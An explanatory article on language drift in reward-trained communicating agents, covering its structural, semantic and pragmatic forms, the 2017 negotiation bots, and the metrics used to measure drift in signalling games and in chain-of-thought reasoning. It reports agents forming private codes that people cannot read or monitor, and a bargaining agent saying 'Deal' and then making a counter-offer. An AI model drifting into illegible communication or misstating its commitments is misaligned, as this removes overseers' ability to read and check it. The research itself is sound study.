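# Structural, semantic and pragmatic language drift, and the games used to measure them

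## Training agents to talk for a reward

Language drift occurs when an artificial agent's messages move away from the human language it first learned as it is trained further for some other goal. In this research, an agent is a neural network that takes an input (a picture, a sentence, a list of goods to share out) and produces words or actions. Drift appears when researchers have two agents solve a task by exchanging messages and score them only on the result. The messages may lose their grammar (structural drift), keep it while words change meaning (semantic drift), or stay true and fluent while the trained partner interprets them differently than a person would (pragmatic drift).

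The study of language drift grew out of emergent communication, the study of agents that learn to communicate by solving tasks together. Brandizzi (2023), in *Towards More Human-like AI Communication*, divides the field into work on languages that machines invent and work on machines that use a human language such as English. Drift belongs to the second kind of work, because an agent must already have a language before it can drift from it.

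### From imitation to reward

The experiments all train an agent first on human text, then on success at the task. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes this as the standard way to build a dialogue agent with a goal.

The first stage is supervised training, which means learning from examples that come with the right answer. The network receives an input together with what a person wrote in response, and the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the person's words become more probable. The product is a language model. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the probability of a whole sentence is the product of these:

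$$p(w_1,\dots,w_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If a model gives the first word of a two-word message a probability of 0.2 and the second word 0.5, the message has probability 0.1. Researchers usually report the negative logarithm of this probability, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is about 2.3 here and grows as the text becomes less like the model's training data. The agent writes a message by sampling, which means it draws a word at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same picture can therefore yield different messages, and the next stage of training depends on that variety.

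In that stage, the agents play a game. A speaker observes something, $o$, and sends a message, $m$. A listener reads the message and takes an action, $a$, such as picking a picture or writing a translation. Both then receive a task reward, which Lu and colleagues write as $R(o,a)$. The message affects this reward only through the listener's action, so the agents have, in their words, "no incentive to preserve the initial language structure".

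After the first stage, researchers can either keep training both agents (a joint listener) or freeze the listener and train only the speaker (a fixed listener). A human could also be the listener, but training takes so many conversations, and conversations with humans are so hard to reproduce, that researchers nearly always use a second network instead.

### How a reward changes a message

Learning from scores for one's own attempts, with no examples to copy, is called reinforcement learning. The simplest method for messages is REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from 1992 ("policy" is the term for the probabilities with which an agent acts, and a gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to raise the score fastest). Its central identity is

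$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\big[R\;\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(m\mid o)\big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the speaker's parameters. In practice the program samples a message, waits for the reward, and shifts the parameters so as to make that message more probable, by an amount proportional to the reward.

Suppose a speaker has to direct a listener to a red ball and can send one of two messages, "the red ball" with probability 0.9 or "red red" with probability 0.1. Each message has one adjustable score, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If the speaker sends "red red" and the listener picks the ball, the reward is 1, and an update with a step size of 0.1 raises the probability of "red red" from 0.100 to about 0.117. If the speaker had sent "the red ball" and earned the same reward, the probability of "red red" would have fallen to about 0.098. The speaker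 sends the English phrase nine times as often, so the changes to the scores cancel on average. When both messages work equally well, the reward therefore favours neither, and which one becomes more likely is a matter of chance. But if the listener acts correctly on "red red" even slightly more often, its probability tends to rise over many updates, because the calculation does not take English grammar or word meanings into account.

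The method is noisy because each update uses a few sampled messages. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) describes the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward so far. A message that earns less than the average then becomes less likely, even if its reward was positive.

The same authors proposed the Gumbel straight-through estimator to avoid the noise. The speaker adds a random number to each word's log-probability and sends the word with the highest total, so the listener reads an ordinary word. When the program works backwards from the listener's error, it treats that choice as a smooth mixture of all the words, so the listener's gradient can pass through the message into the speaker's parameters.

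This substitution makes the gradient slightly wrong. According to *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), lowering a setting called the temperature reduces this bias but adds noise. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) found that REINFORCE usually needed five times as many updates to converge as the Gumbel method. The choice between the two matters less for drift. Lu and colleagues used the Gumbel method and still expected drift, because it too optimises only the task.

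One more quantity recurs in this research. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_m q(m)\,\log\frac{q(m)}{p(m)}$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the speaker in the example drifts until it uses its two messages equally often, the divergence of its new distribution from the old one is about 0.51. In the other direction it is 0.37, so KL divergence is a distance only in a loose sense.

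Researchers use the divergence between agents' messages and a language model both to measure drift and to restrain it, by lowering the reward as the divergence grows. Havrylov and Titov tried such a penalty with a language model of image captions. They noted that it makes messages statistically similar to English, but that the word "red" may still come to mean blue.

### Starting from English, starting from nothing

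Havrylov and Titov's agents started with no English. The speaker saw a photograph and wrote a string using a vocabulary of 10,000 meaningless symbols, and the listener had to find the photograph among 127 others. When strings could have up to five symbols, symbol 5747 at the start of a string came to signal an animal, and 5747 5747 7125 came to signal a particular type of bear. In third position, 5747 matched no category that the researchers could name.

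Such codes can be far less orderly. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) had one agent question another about a hidden object, one of 64 that differed in colour, shape and style. The agents reached near-perfect reward in training under every condition. But when the answering agent had a large vocabulary, it mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. Both 14 followed by 31 and 40 followed by 1, for example, meant a filled red triangle. On combinations of features absent from training, success fell to 25.6%. The agents used symbols with consistent meanings, one for each colour or shape, only after the researchers cut the answering agent's vocabulary to four and erased its memory between rounds.

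In these experiments, task reward alone shapes the code. Agents that start from English pose a different problem, and Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, call them *tabula inscripta*, a slate already written on. Their words have meanings before the game begins, so drift can be measured from a known starting point. Lee and colleagues chose a translation relay for this reason, since human reference sentences exist for every message in it. Drifted English is also easier to misread than a code like 5747, because it still consists of English words and people tend to assume those words mean what they used to.

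### The negotiation agents of 2017

The problem became widely known through *Deal or No Deal?*, a 2017 paper by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory and Georgia Tech. They collected 5,808 dialogues in which pairs of people divided a small pool of books, hats and balls. Each person had a private list of what the items were worth, adding up to ten points, and both got nothing if they reported different deals at the end. The researchers trained a network to imitate these dialogues, then improved it with REINFORCE by having it bargain against another copy of itself and rewarding it with the points it won.

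The paper mentions drift in only one sentence, in its method section. The researchers kept the partner frozen because updating both agents "led to divergence from human language". As a further safeguard, they made one supervised update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement updates. The paper includes no examples of garbled conversation and no measurements of the runs that diverged, so it shows that drift happened under joint training but not how far it went.

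Lewis and colleagues report that, with the safeguards in place, perplexity on human test dialogues rose from 5.47 to 5.86. Perplexity is a per-word version of NLL that can be read as the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. Here it measures how well the model predicts people's messages, not how closely its own messages resemble English, and Lewis and colleagues warn that a rise may reflect a different bargaining strategy rather than a loss of quality.

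Against the imitation model, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its partner's 4.2. Against people it averaged 4.3, slightly below the imitation model's 4.7, because more conversations ended without a deal. The researchers partly blame its habit of rephrasing the same demand turn after turn, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people. A version that also planned ahead by simulating the rest of the conversation would begin a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then make a counter-offer, which frustrated its human partners. In the human dialogues, such openings usually came near the end, when the other side rarely bargained further, and the researchers suspect the model learned to exploit this pattern. So even keeping the partner frozen and regularly training on human text did not stop the model from using some phrases in unusual ways.

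On 20 June 2017 *The Atlantic* printed an exchange between two bots named Alice and Bob, which Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017) reproduces. One bot repeats that balls "have zero to me to me to me", and the other answers with strings of "i" and "everything else". Over the summer, news reports began to claim that Facebook had shut the bots down in alarm. Mike Lewis, the paper's first author, told the fact-checking site Snopes that there had been no panic. He said that some early runs had rewarded the agents only for reaching their goal, and that his team stopped those runs and changed the training after the words stopped making sense to people. Mark Wilson, who wrote one of the most widely copied articles, also told the Indian outlet BOOM that Facebook had only reprogrammed the bots. The dates support this account, since the paper came out in June with the frozen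 partner already in it, weeks before the headlines about a shutdown.

It is harder to settle whether the garbled lines amounted to a language. Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, compared them to a shorthand in which saying "the" five times asks for five copies of an item. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, similarly reads one line as claiming three items and leaving the rest to the partner, and calls the code efficient. The paper doesn't test that reading, and the printed lines are longer than the plain English would be. A Facebook spokesperson said that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal, which suggests that some information got through, but nobody published how often deals were reached. The linguist writing at Language Log doubted that the system had anything like the words, phrases and sentences of a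 human language.

Lewis stopped the runs because the project was meant to produce bots that could talk with people. A person cannot take over the listener's part in a code that two networks have developed, and Lu and colleagues note that drifted agents perform poorly with human partners. Drifted agents are also harder to supervise. Someone who wants to know what an agent has offered, or whether it described the goods truthfully, has to read the messages. A high task score does not provide this information, since agents can earn one in a code that only they share. Nobody can translate the messages either. Big Think's *Facebook Catches Two Chatbots Speaking Their Own Language* repeats Batra's remark that "there aren't bilingual speakers of AI and human languages". Kahn expects the difficulty to return if developers build agents that keep learning by reinforcement while they work with one another,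 because such agents might well develop ways of communicating that people would struggle to decipher and monitor.

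## Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift defined

The messages Facebook's bots exchanged in 2017 were obviously not ordinary English. But messages can also drift while still reading like normal sentences, and then a reader may not notice. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) therefore distinguishes structural, semantic and pragmatic drift.

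### One scene, three messages

Suppose a speaker and a listener both see two pictures. In the left one, a girl stands in a park holding a kite, with a dog beside her. The right one is the same except that she is holding a ball. Only the speaker knows that the left picture is the target, and the listener has to pick it. Before any training on task reward, the speaker would write "the girl is holding a kite". After joint training with the listener, it might write one of the messages below, and the listener would pick the left picture every time.

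| Drift | Message | Grammatical? | True of the left picture? | A person would pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | girl holding kite kite | No | Yes, as far as the words go | Left |
| Semantic | the girl is holding a ball | Yes | No | Right |
| Pragmatic | the girl has a dog | Yes | Yes | Either, by guessing |

Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. In "girl holding kite kite", the articles are missing and a word repeats, but each word keeps its English meaning, so a person can still work out the answer. Lu and colleagues give a milder example, in which "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?".

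In semantic drift, messages no longer match what they describe if the words are read in their ordinary sense. "The girl is holding a ball" is good English, but if the speaker and listener now use "ball" for kites, a person would pick the wrong picture and have no reason to suspect a mistake. One speaker that Lazaridou and colleagues trained used "tree" for the ground.

Pragmatic drift can leave both grammar and truth intact. Pragmatics is the study of what people convey in context beyond the literal meaning of their words. "The girl has a dog" fits the two pictures equally well, so a person has to guess. The trained listener gets it right because, for instance, the speaker mentioned dogs during training mainly when the target contained a kite. In Lazaridou and colleagues' real example, "Mike has a hat" was true of both pictures, yet the trained listener chose correctly. They suggest that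 the two networks had developed a shared convention, under which the sentence might have meant that Mike has a yellow hat or that the target picture has darker pixels, but they did not establish which.

Each kind can occur without the other two. The message "is cat?" shows this for structural drift, and for the others researchers have built experiments that rule out the other kinds. In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) trained two networks to play a strategy game together, one giving orders and the other carrying them out. The first could choose only from the 500 instructions that human players had used most often, all of them well formed, so its grammar could not drift. The meanings still shifted, and when told to "create spearman", the second network might build a swordsman. To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues had a speaker choose among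 captions that people had written for the target picture. Every message was therefore fluent and true, and any private convention had to lie in how the listener interpreted it.

Pragmatic drift has a less clear boundary. Lazaridou and colleagues define it as a divergence between a human's interpretation of a message and the one that the speaker assumes. Taken literally, this definition also covers semantic drift such as "the girl is holding a ball", because a person thinks of a ball when the speaker assumes a kite. The term is most useful for differences that remain when the message is grammatical and literally true. Semantic drift does not always lead a person to the wrong choice. If the speaker wrote "the girl is holding a kite beside a spoon", using "spoon" for the dog, a human listener would be puzzled but would still pick the left picture.

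### Where the terms come from

The distinction between drift in grammar and drift in meaning began with two remedies that Lee and colleagues tried in their 2019 study of a translation relay. They added to the task reward a syntactic constraint, which favoured messages that a language model rated as probable, and a semantic constraint, which favoured messages that fitted a picture of the scene. They illustrated the difference with a speaker who wants to convey "2 elephants and 1 lion". With no constraints, the speaker might say "floopy globber". With only the syntactic constraint, it might say "democracy is a political system", which is correct English about something else. With both, it might say "a pair of elephants and a large feline".

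A year later Lazaridou and colleagues based a classification of drift on these remedies. They renamed syntactic drift "structural", kept "semantic", and added pragmatic drift after finding that a speaker's success with its trained partner did not predict its success with people. Brandizzi follows this scheme in his 2023 review, describing structural and semantic drift as the "canonical" forms and pragmatic drift as an additional one.

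Lu and colleagues, also in 2020, credit Lazaridou and colleagues with the classification but list a different third type, functional drift, in which language "results in unexpected actions". In their example, an agent agrees to a deal and then carries out a different trade.

Functional drift is a mismatch between what an agent says and what it does, while pragmatic drift is a mismatch between how a person and the trained partner interpret the same words. Suppose a bargaining agent writes "you take the hats, I take the books", the partner accepts, and the agent then claims a hat. This is functional drift without pragmatic drift, because a person and the partner would have understood the sentence in the same way, but the agent's action does not follow from it. "The girl has a dog" is an example of pragmatic drift without functional drift, because the listener does what the speaker wanted, but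 a person would have understood the message differently. The negotiation agent that opened with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer comes closer to functional drift, since people knew what the word should have committed it to.

Researchers can detect functional drift by comparing messages with later actions, but to detect pragmatic drift, they need to know how a person would interpret the message. Lu and colleagues measured structural and semantic drift in their experiments but reported no measure of functional drift.

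Other papers use the word "semantic" more broadly. Jacob and colleagues would count the swordsman in the strategy game as an example of semantic drift, because the order no longer has its ordinary meaning for the network that carries it out. The example would also fit Lu and colleagues' description of functional drift, since the order leads to an unexpected action. Jacob and colleagues define semantic drift precisely using a simple game in which the messages are "push red" and "push blue". They write $E(a\mid m)$ for the probability that the listener takes action $a$ on receiving message $m$. At the start, this probability is above one half whenever $m$ means "do $a$" in English, and semantic drift has occurred if training pushes it below one half.

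*Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic drift" even more broadly, for any utterances that satisfy the listener but diverge from the meanings and conventions of natural language. This definition covers all three of Lazaridou and colleagues' kinds of drift, so results about "semantic drift" in different papers may not concern the same fault.

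### Measuring grammar and meaning

To measure structural drift, researchers use a language model trained on human text to compute $\log p(m)$, the logarithm of the probability it gives each message $m$. The model is unconditional, so its input includes the words but not the picture. A lower value indicates more drift. Lu and colleagues report the negative of this value, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). In the kite scene, "girl holding kite kite" would score badly, while "the girl is holding a ball" and "the girl has a dog" would score about as well as the original sentence. Every extra word lowers $\log p(m)$, so a long message scores below a short one of equal fluency unless the researcher divides by the number of words.

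For semantic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues use a model that also receives the target picture $i$ and has learned from pictures with human captions:

$$\log p(m\mid i)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},i)$$

Suppose that, given the left picture and the words "the girl is holding a", this model assigns "kite" a probability of 0.6 and "ball" a probability of 0.01. Replacing "kite" with "ball" then lowers the score by $\log 60$, about 4.1. Bad grammar also lowers the score, because the formula gives the probability of the whole wording. The score doesn't depend on the other picture, so "the girl has a dog" still scores high.

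Lu and colleagues measure semantic drift by image retrieval instead. A separately trained network, the ranker, gives a score $s(m,i)$ for how well a message fits a picture. It compares each message $m_k$ with the correct picture $i_k$ and 19 others, and the measure is the share of the $N$ messages for which the correct picture comes first:

$$\mathrm{R1}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[s(m_k,i_k)>\max_{j\neq k}s(m_k,i_j)\Big]$$

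The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so random choice would give 5%. The grounding term that Lee and colleagues added to the reward, $\log p_G(i\mid m)$, likewise goes from the message to the picture. Bayes' rule shows why the direction matters. If 20 pictures are equally likely beforehand, then

$$p(i\mid m)=\frac{p(m\mid i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{20}p(m\mid i_j)}$$

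If bad grammar makes a message less probable by the same factor for every picture, that factor cancels when the pictures are ranked. "Girl holding kite kite" can therefore still retrieve the picture with the kite, so retrieval should separate meaning from grammar better than $\log p(m\mid i)$ does. The separation is imperfect in practice, because a ranker trained on normal captions may handle garbled ones poorly.

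### BLEU

Where a human reference text exists for each message, researchers can also count shared words. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, a 2002 paper from IBM, proposed this as a cheap substitute for human judges of machine translation. Their score counts n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each $n$ from 1 to 4 it uses a precision $p_n$, the share of the n-grams in the machine's text that also occur in a reference:

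$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in a reference}\big)}{\sum_{g}\text{count of } g \text{ in the output}}$$

The sum runs over the distinct n-grams $g$. If there are several references, the limit for $g$ is its highest count in any single reference. Without the minimum, a machine could repeat a common word and get a precision of 1. In Papineni and colleagues' example, the output is "the" repeated seven times, and the reference "The cat is on the mat" contains the word twice, so the single-word precision is 2/7.

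Precision alone would favour very short outputs, since two safe words can both be correct. BLEU therefore includes a brevity penalty, $BP$, based on the length of the output, $c$, and the length of the reference, $r$:

$$\mathrm{BLEU}=BP\cdot\exp\Big(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4}\log p_n\Big),\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & c>r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & c\le r\end{cases}$$

The exponential of the averaged logarithms is the geometric mean of the four precisions. Papineni and colleagues associate single-word matches with adequacy, meaning that the content is present, and longer matches with fluency.

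In the kite scene the reference is "the girl is holding a kite". The drifted message "the girl is holding a ball" shares with it five of six words, four of five pairs of neighbouring words, three of four triples and two of three four-word sequences. The lengths are equal, so there is no penalty, and the score is the fourth root of one third, or about 0.76. "Girl holding kite kite" names the right object but scores zero because it shares no pair with the reference. "The girl has a dog" is true but also scores zero because it shares no triple. Papineni and colleagues intended the score for whole collections of text, where they add up the counts over all sentences before dividing and such accidents partly average out.

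BLEU counts matches of both single words and longer sequences, so it mixes semantic with structural drift. Lu and colleagues use it as their overall measure. In the translation relay, a fall in the BLEU score of the English messages counts as drift. Papers on drift usually multiply the score by 100. Even good texts score far below the maximum on this scale. In the IBM study, a human translator scored about 35 against four references and 26 against two.

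Lazaridou and colleagues measure overlap more simply, as the share of single words and of three-word sequences that a message has in common with human captions of the target picture. They treat both shares as rough measures of semantic drift, assuming that the captions cover everything true of the picture.

Human judges can separate structural from semantic drift to some extent. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose the better of two English messages. In one task, the judges also saw the French sentence the speaker had translated, so they could consider its meaning. In the other, they saw only the English, which made grammar the main basis for choosing.

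### Measuring interpretation

No language model can supply a person's interpretation of a message directly, and Lazaridou and colleagues consider pragmatic drift the hardest kind to detect automatically. Their proxy compares how often two listeners pick the target after receiving messages from the same speaker:

$$\Delta=A_{\text{joint}}-A_{\text{human}}$$

Here $A_{\text{joint}}$ is the share of games in which the jointly trained listener succeeds and $A_{\text{human}}$ is the share in which people do. If every message were as ambiguous as "the girl has a dog" and the trained listener always chose correctly, people would be right half the time and $\Delta$ would be 0.5. If every message instead swapped "ball" for "kite", people would always choose wrongly and $\Delta$ would be 1. So $\Delta$ measures failure to communicate with people, whatever the cause. It is evidence of pragmatic drift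 in particular only when the messages are known to be fluent and true, as in the experiment with human captions.

Some researchers replace the person with another network that had no chance to adapt to the speaker. Wang and colleagues compare a speaker's success with the listener used in training and with one trained separately. On new games, one speaker with a very large vocabulary scored 94% with the first listener and 36% with the second, where guessing would give 33%. Jacob and colleagues do the reverse and give the trained listener orders from a different speaker, such as one that only imitates people. A poor result in either test suggests a private convention, but does not show whether it lies in the words' meanings or in how the listener uses context.

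Jacob and colleagues also check meanings one by one. They send orders to build each type of unit and add up the probabilities that the listener builds something else:

$$\sum_{u\neq v}P(\text{builds } v\mid \text{told to build } u)$$

The sum is zero if the listener always builds what the order names, and it was 2.98 for one jointly trained listener. This test shows which words have shifted, but it only works in games where each order has one obviously correct response.

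### One divergence for everything

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, define drift as a single quantity. They study language models that write out their reasoning (a chain of thought, $z$) before giving an answer, $y$, to a prompt, $x$. If $P_H$ is the distribution of what people would write and $\pi$ is the model, drift is the expected KL divergence between them:

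$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(z,y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z,y\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Lost grammar and altered word meanings can both raise this number, so it merges the kinds. The chain rule for KL divergence splits it along a different line:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(z\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(z\mid x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_H}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_H(y\mid z,x)\,\|\,\pi(y\mid z,x)\big)\big]$$

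The first term concerns the wording of the reasoning, and the second concerns the answer that follows it. Sullivan and Koller count a change in the second term as drift even if the wording stays the same. They argue that if a model kept writing the faulty reasoning people write on a task they usually get wrong, but then answered correctly, that reasoning must have come to mean something else. This is close to pragmatic drift, because a person would draw a different conclusion from the same text. But the definition counts better content as drift as well as stranger language. A model that solved the task with clear and correct English reasoning would also move away from $P_H$, since people seldom produce such solutions.

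The order of the two distributions in the formula also matters. Because the human distribution comes first, the divergence is an average over texts that people write, and it rises mostly when the model stops producing them. If a model matches human writing nine times in ten and otherwise prints a string that people would produce once in a million texts, the divergence is only about 0.11, but reversing the two distributions raises it to about 1.06. Lu and colleagues point out that the reversed version contains the structural measure, because it equals the average NLL of the agent's messages minus their entropy, a measure of how varied they are.

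Nobody can compute $P_H$ for a real language, so Sullivan and Koller measure legibility instead. Three small language models read growing portions of the reasoning, without the original question, and guess which answer the model went on to give. Sullivan and Koller infer more drift when fewer guesses are correct, but they cannot tell from a wrong guess whether the grammar, the words' meanings or the link between reasoning and answer has changed.

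## Why task reward does not fix what words mean

A listener that trains together with its speaker can learn to follow almost any consistent use of words, so the pair may earn the same reward in a private code as in English. In small games with a known vocabulary, researchers can prove this and check each word for drift.

### Six codes with the same reward

Suppose a speaker sees a kite, a ball or a hat and sends one of the words "kite", "ball" and "hat". The listener cannot see the object and has to pick it from the three. Both receive a reward of 1 for a correct pick and 0 otherwise. This is a Lewis signalling game, named after the philosopher David Lewis, who described such games in 1969.

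If the speaker swaps "kite" and "ball" and the listener swaps them back, nothing happens to the reward. The speaker sees a kite and sends "ball", and the listener picks the kite. The same holds for any reshuffling of the words. Let $s$ be the rule by which the speaker turns an object $o$ into a word, $r$ the rule by which the listener turns a word into a pick, and $\pi$ a reshuffling. If the speaker applies $\pi$ and the listener undoes it, the pick is

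$$r\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(s(o)))\big)=r(s(o))$$

which is what it was before. Agents that choose their words with some randomness are no exception. Their expected reward is a sum over all possible words, and renaming the words only changes the order of the terms.

A code earns full reward when every object has its own word and the listener knows which word means which object. There are three choices of word for the kite, two left for the ball and one for the hat, so 3! = 6 codes, including English, do equally well.

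| Word for kite | Word for ball | Word for hat | Reward with a joint listener that has learned the code | Reward with a listener frozen in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| kite | ball | hat | 1 | 1 |
| ball | kite | hat | 1 | 1/3 |
| hat | ball | kite | 1 | 1/3 |
| kite | hat | ball | 1 | 1/3 |
| ball | hat | kite | 1 | 0 |
| hat | kite | ball | 1 | 0 |

Freezing the listener makes the swap lower the reward, because the listener can no longer learn to undo it. But the speaker is then rewarded for matching whatever the frozen network learned, including its mistakes. If that network confuses kites with balls, the speaker gets the most reward by confusing them too. And if the network interprets "kite kite" as accurately as "kite", repeating the word still doesn't lower the reward.

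*Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* describes the smallest case, in which two states and two signals allow two equally good codes.

That 2025 paper explains that the tie arises because the signals start out with no meaning, so agents trained separately can settle on different codes. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) calls such relabellings symmetries and points out that separately trained agents have no good way to choose between them. If two pairs each settle on one of the six codes at random and then swap listeners, they succeed one time in three on average, which is no better than guessing. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) still treats these equivalent but incompatible solutions as a central difficulty for agents that meet for the first time.

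The argument holds only if the reward ignores the wording. Suppose instead that sending the three words carries penalties of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and that kites come up 60% of the time, balls 30% and hats 10%. Using the word with the smallest penalty for the kite and the one with the largest for the hat gives an average penalty of 0.05 per message, while the reverse gives 0.15, so one of the six codes is now best. *Quasi-Equivalence Discovery for Zero-Shot Emergent Communication* (2021) uses such differences in penalty and frequency to let separately trained agents coordinate without an agreed language. However, the code with the lowest average penalty matches English only if English happens to assign its words in the same way.

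The argument also applies to whole sentences, since the agents could swap those too. Sullivan and Koller prove that when language models are rewarded only for their final answers, the reward sets no upper limit on drift in their reasoning.

### Codes invented from scratch

Games with agents that start with no language show what codes reward alone produces. Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) ran such a game as a check before they turned to photographs and English dialogue in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their toy world had 64 "images", each with one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles. A questioner had to find out two of these properties, such as shape and colour, by exchanging symbols with an answerer that could see the image.

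When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the question and gave each of the 64 images its own symbol. With exactly 64 symbols there are 64! such codes, about $10^{89}$, and all of them earn full reward. Das and colleagues then limited the questioner to three symbols and the answerer to four, with two rounds in which each sent one symbol. Two answers allow only 16 combinations, too few to identify 64 images, so the answerer had to take the question into account. The questioner came to use X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. After X, the answers 1 to 4 meant purple, green, blue and red.

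Kottur and colleagues systematically varied these limits in the same world. They trained on about 80% of the objects and tested on the rest to see whether the code was compositional, meaning that its parts have stable meanings that speakers can recombine to describe new objects.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer remembers earlier rounds | Success on training objects | Success on new objects |
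|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 100% | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 100% | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 100% | 74.4% |

The middle row is the most surprising, because Kottur and colleagues had thought that twelve answer symbols, exactly one for each shape, colour and style, might be enough to produce an orderly code. Instead, the questioner used its first symbol to name the pair of properties it wanted, and the answerer spread the 16 possible answers over combinations of its two symbols. The same symbol meant different things in different rounds and for different questions, so a dictionary of single symbols would have been useless. A reader could not tell this from the agents' perfect score on the training objects.

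The test on new objects is small, with only 78 games (six tasks for each of 13 objects), of which the agents solved 20, 30 and 58. Still, the differences are large and fit the codes that the researchers found when they read the exchanges.

Even the orderly code was unreadable without a key. If each question symbol stands for one property and each answer symbol for one value of it, there are 3! ways to match question symbols to properties and, for each of the three properties, 4! ways to match answer symbols to values. That makes 3! × (4!)³ = 82,944 possible codes. Tighter limits on the channel made the code more regular, but they gave the agents no reason to choose one of these codes over another.

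### A toy language with a known right answer

If two agents start out speaking perfect English, they already earn full reward, so they have no reason to switch to another code that would earn the same. Something has to give them a reason to drift, such as a word that they learned badly from the human examples.

Lu and colleagues built a Lewis game to observe this word by word. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, which makes $5^5=3{,}125$ objects. The language has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and a message is five words in a fixed order. The correct message for an object with the values 2, 4, 1, 5 and 3 is words 2, 9, 11, 20 and 23. The speaker sees the object, and the listener has to reconstruct all five values from the message.

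Since the correct message $\mathcal{L}(o)$ is known for every object, two scores can be computed on the $N$ objects kept out of training:

$$\mathrm{LS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[s(o)_i=\mathcal{L}(o)_i\big],\qquad \mathrm{TS}=\frac{1}{5N}\sum_{o}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}\big[r(s(o))_i=o_i\big]$$

The language score, LS, is the share of words that the speaker gets right. The task score, TS, is the share of values that the listener reconstructs correctly. If the task score is 90% and the language score is 80%, the listener must have recovered at least 10% of the values even though the speaker used the wrong words for them. To do this, the listener must either have learned to read the wrong words or be able to guess the values from the rest of the message. Equal scores do not rule out a private code, because the listener may misread some correct words while decoding some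 wrong ones.

Lu and colleagues first trained both agents on 10 labelled objects, after which their task and language scores were both about 65%. They then trained the pair for task reward on 30 other objects. Both scores rose on the remaining objects, but the task score finished higher. The same happened when they also kept training the agents on the 10 labelled objects. Agents that started from random parameters had a language score close to zero, yet their task score was only slightly below that of the pretrained pair.

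The language score rose during reward training, so on average the speaker moved closer to the correct language. The gap between the scores could come from mistakes that were there from the start and that the listener learned to decode, rather than from drift. A single word gives clearer evidence of drift. After the first stage, the speaker's most probable word for value 22 was the correct one, word 22. During reward training, the probability of word 22 fell until word 21, which belongs to a different value of the same property, became the most probable.

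The number of labelled objects was deliberately small because, with more of them, the agents solved the game in the correct language and there was no drift to study. If the 10 objects were a random sample, about three of the 25 words would be missing from them on average. That is too few to explain an error rate of 35%, so the networks must also have failed to generalise from words they had seen.

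*On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication* (Lowe, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) examined what reward does with such gaps. Its simplest game used a made-up language of ten words for ten objects, and the agents were given examples for four of the words. Reward training then gave the unknown words sensible meanings, because two objects that share a word cannot both be identified. In terms of the relabelling argument, the four examples cut the number of fully rewarded codes from 10! (about 3.6 million) to 6! (720), and reward cannot narrow these down further. When the researchers gave the examples after reward training instead, the agents corrected the words in the examples but ended up with several words for the same object, and the code no longer solved the task.

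A learner who knows how the language is built needs few examples. For a larger game with 60 words, Lowe and colleagues calculate that 14 well-chosen examples are enough to determine every word's meaning if the learner assumes one word per value. Their networks did not assume this and needed more examples. They also found that reward training can undo part of what the examples taught.

### When a bad start leads to a swapped code

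Jacob and colleagues worked out exactly which starting points lead to drift in their game with the messages "push red" and "push blue". The speaker sees a triangle or a square. The listener earns the reward by pushing the red button for a triangle and the blue one for a square. Each agent has a single adjustable number. For the speaker it is $s$, the probability of sending the correct English message, and for the listener it is $\ell$, the probability of doing what the message says. The pair succeeds if both follow English or both reverse it:

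$$J=s\,\ell+(1-s)(1-\ell)$$

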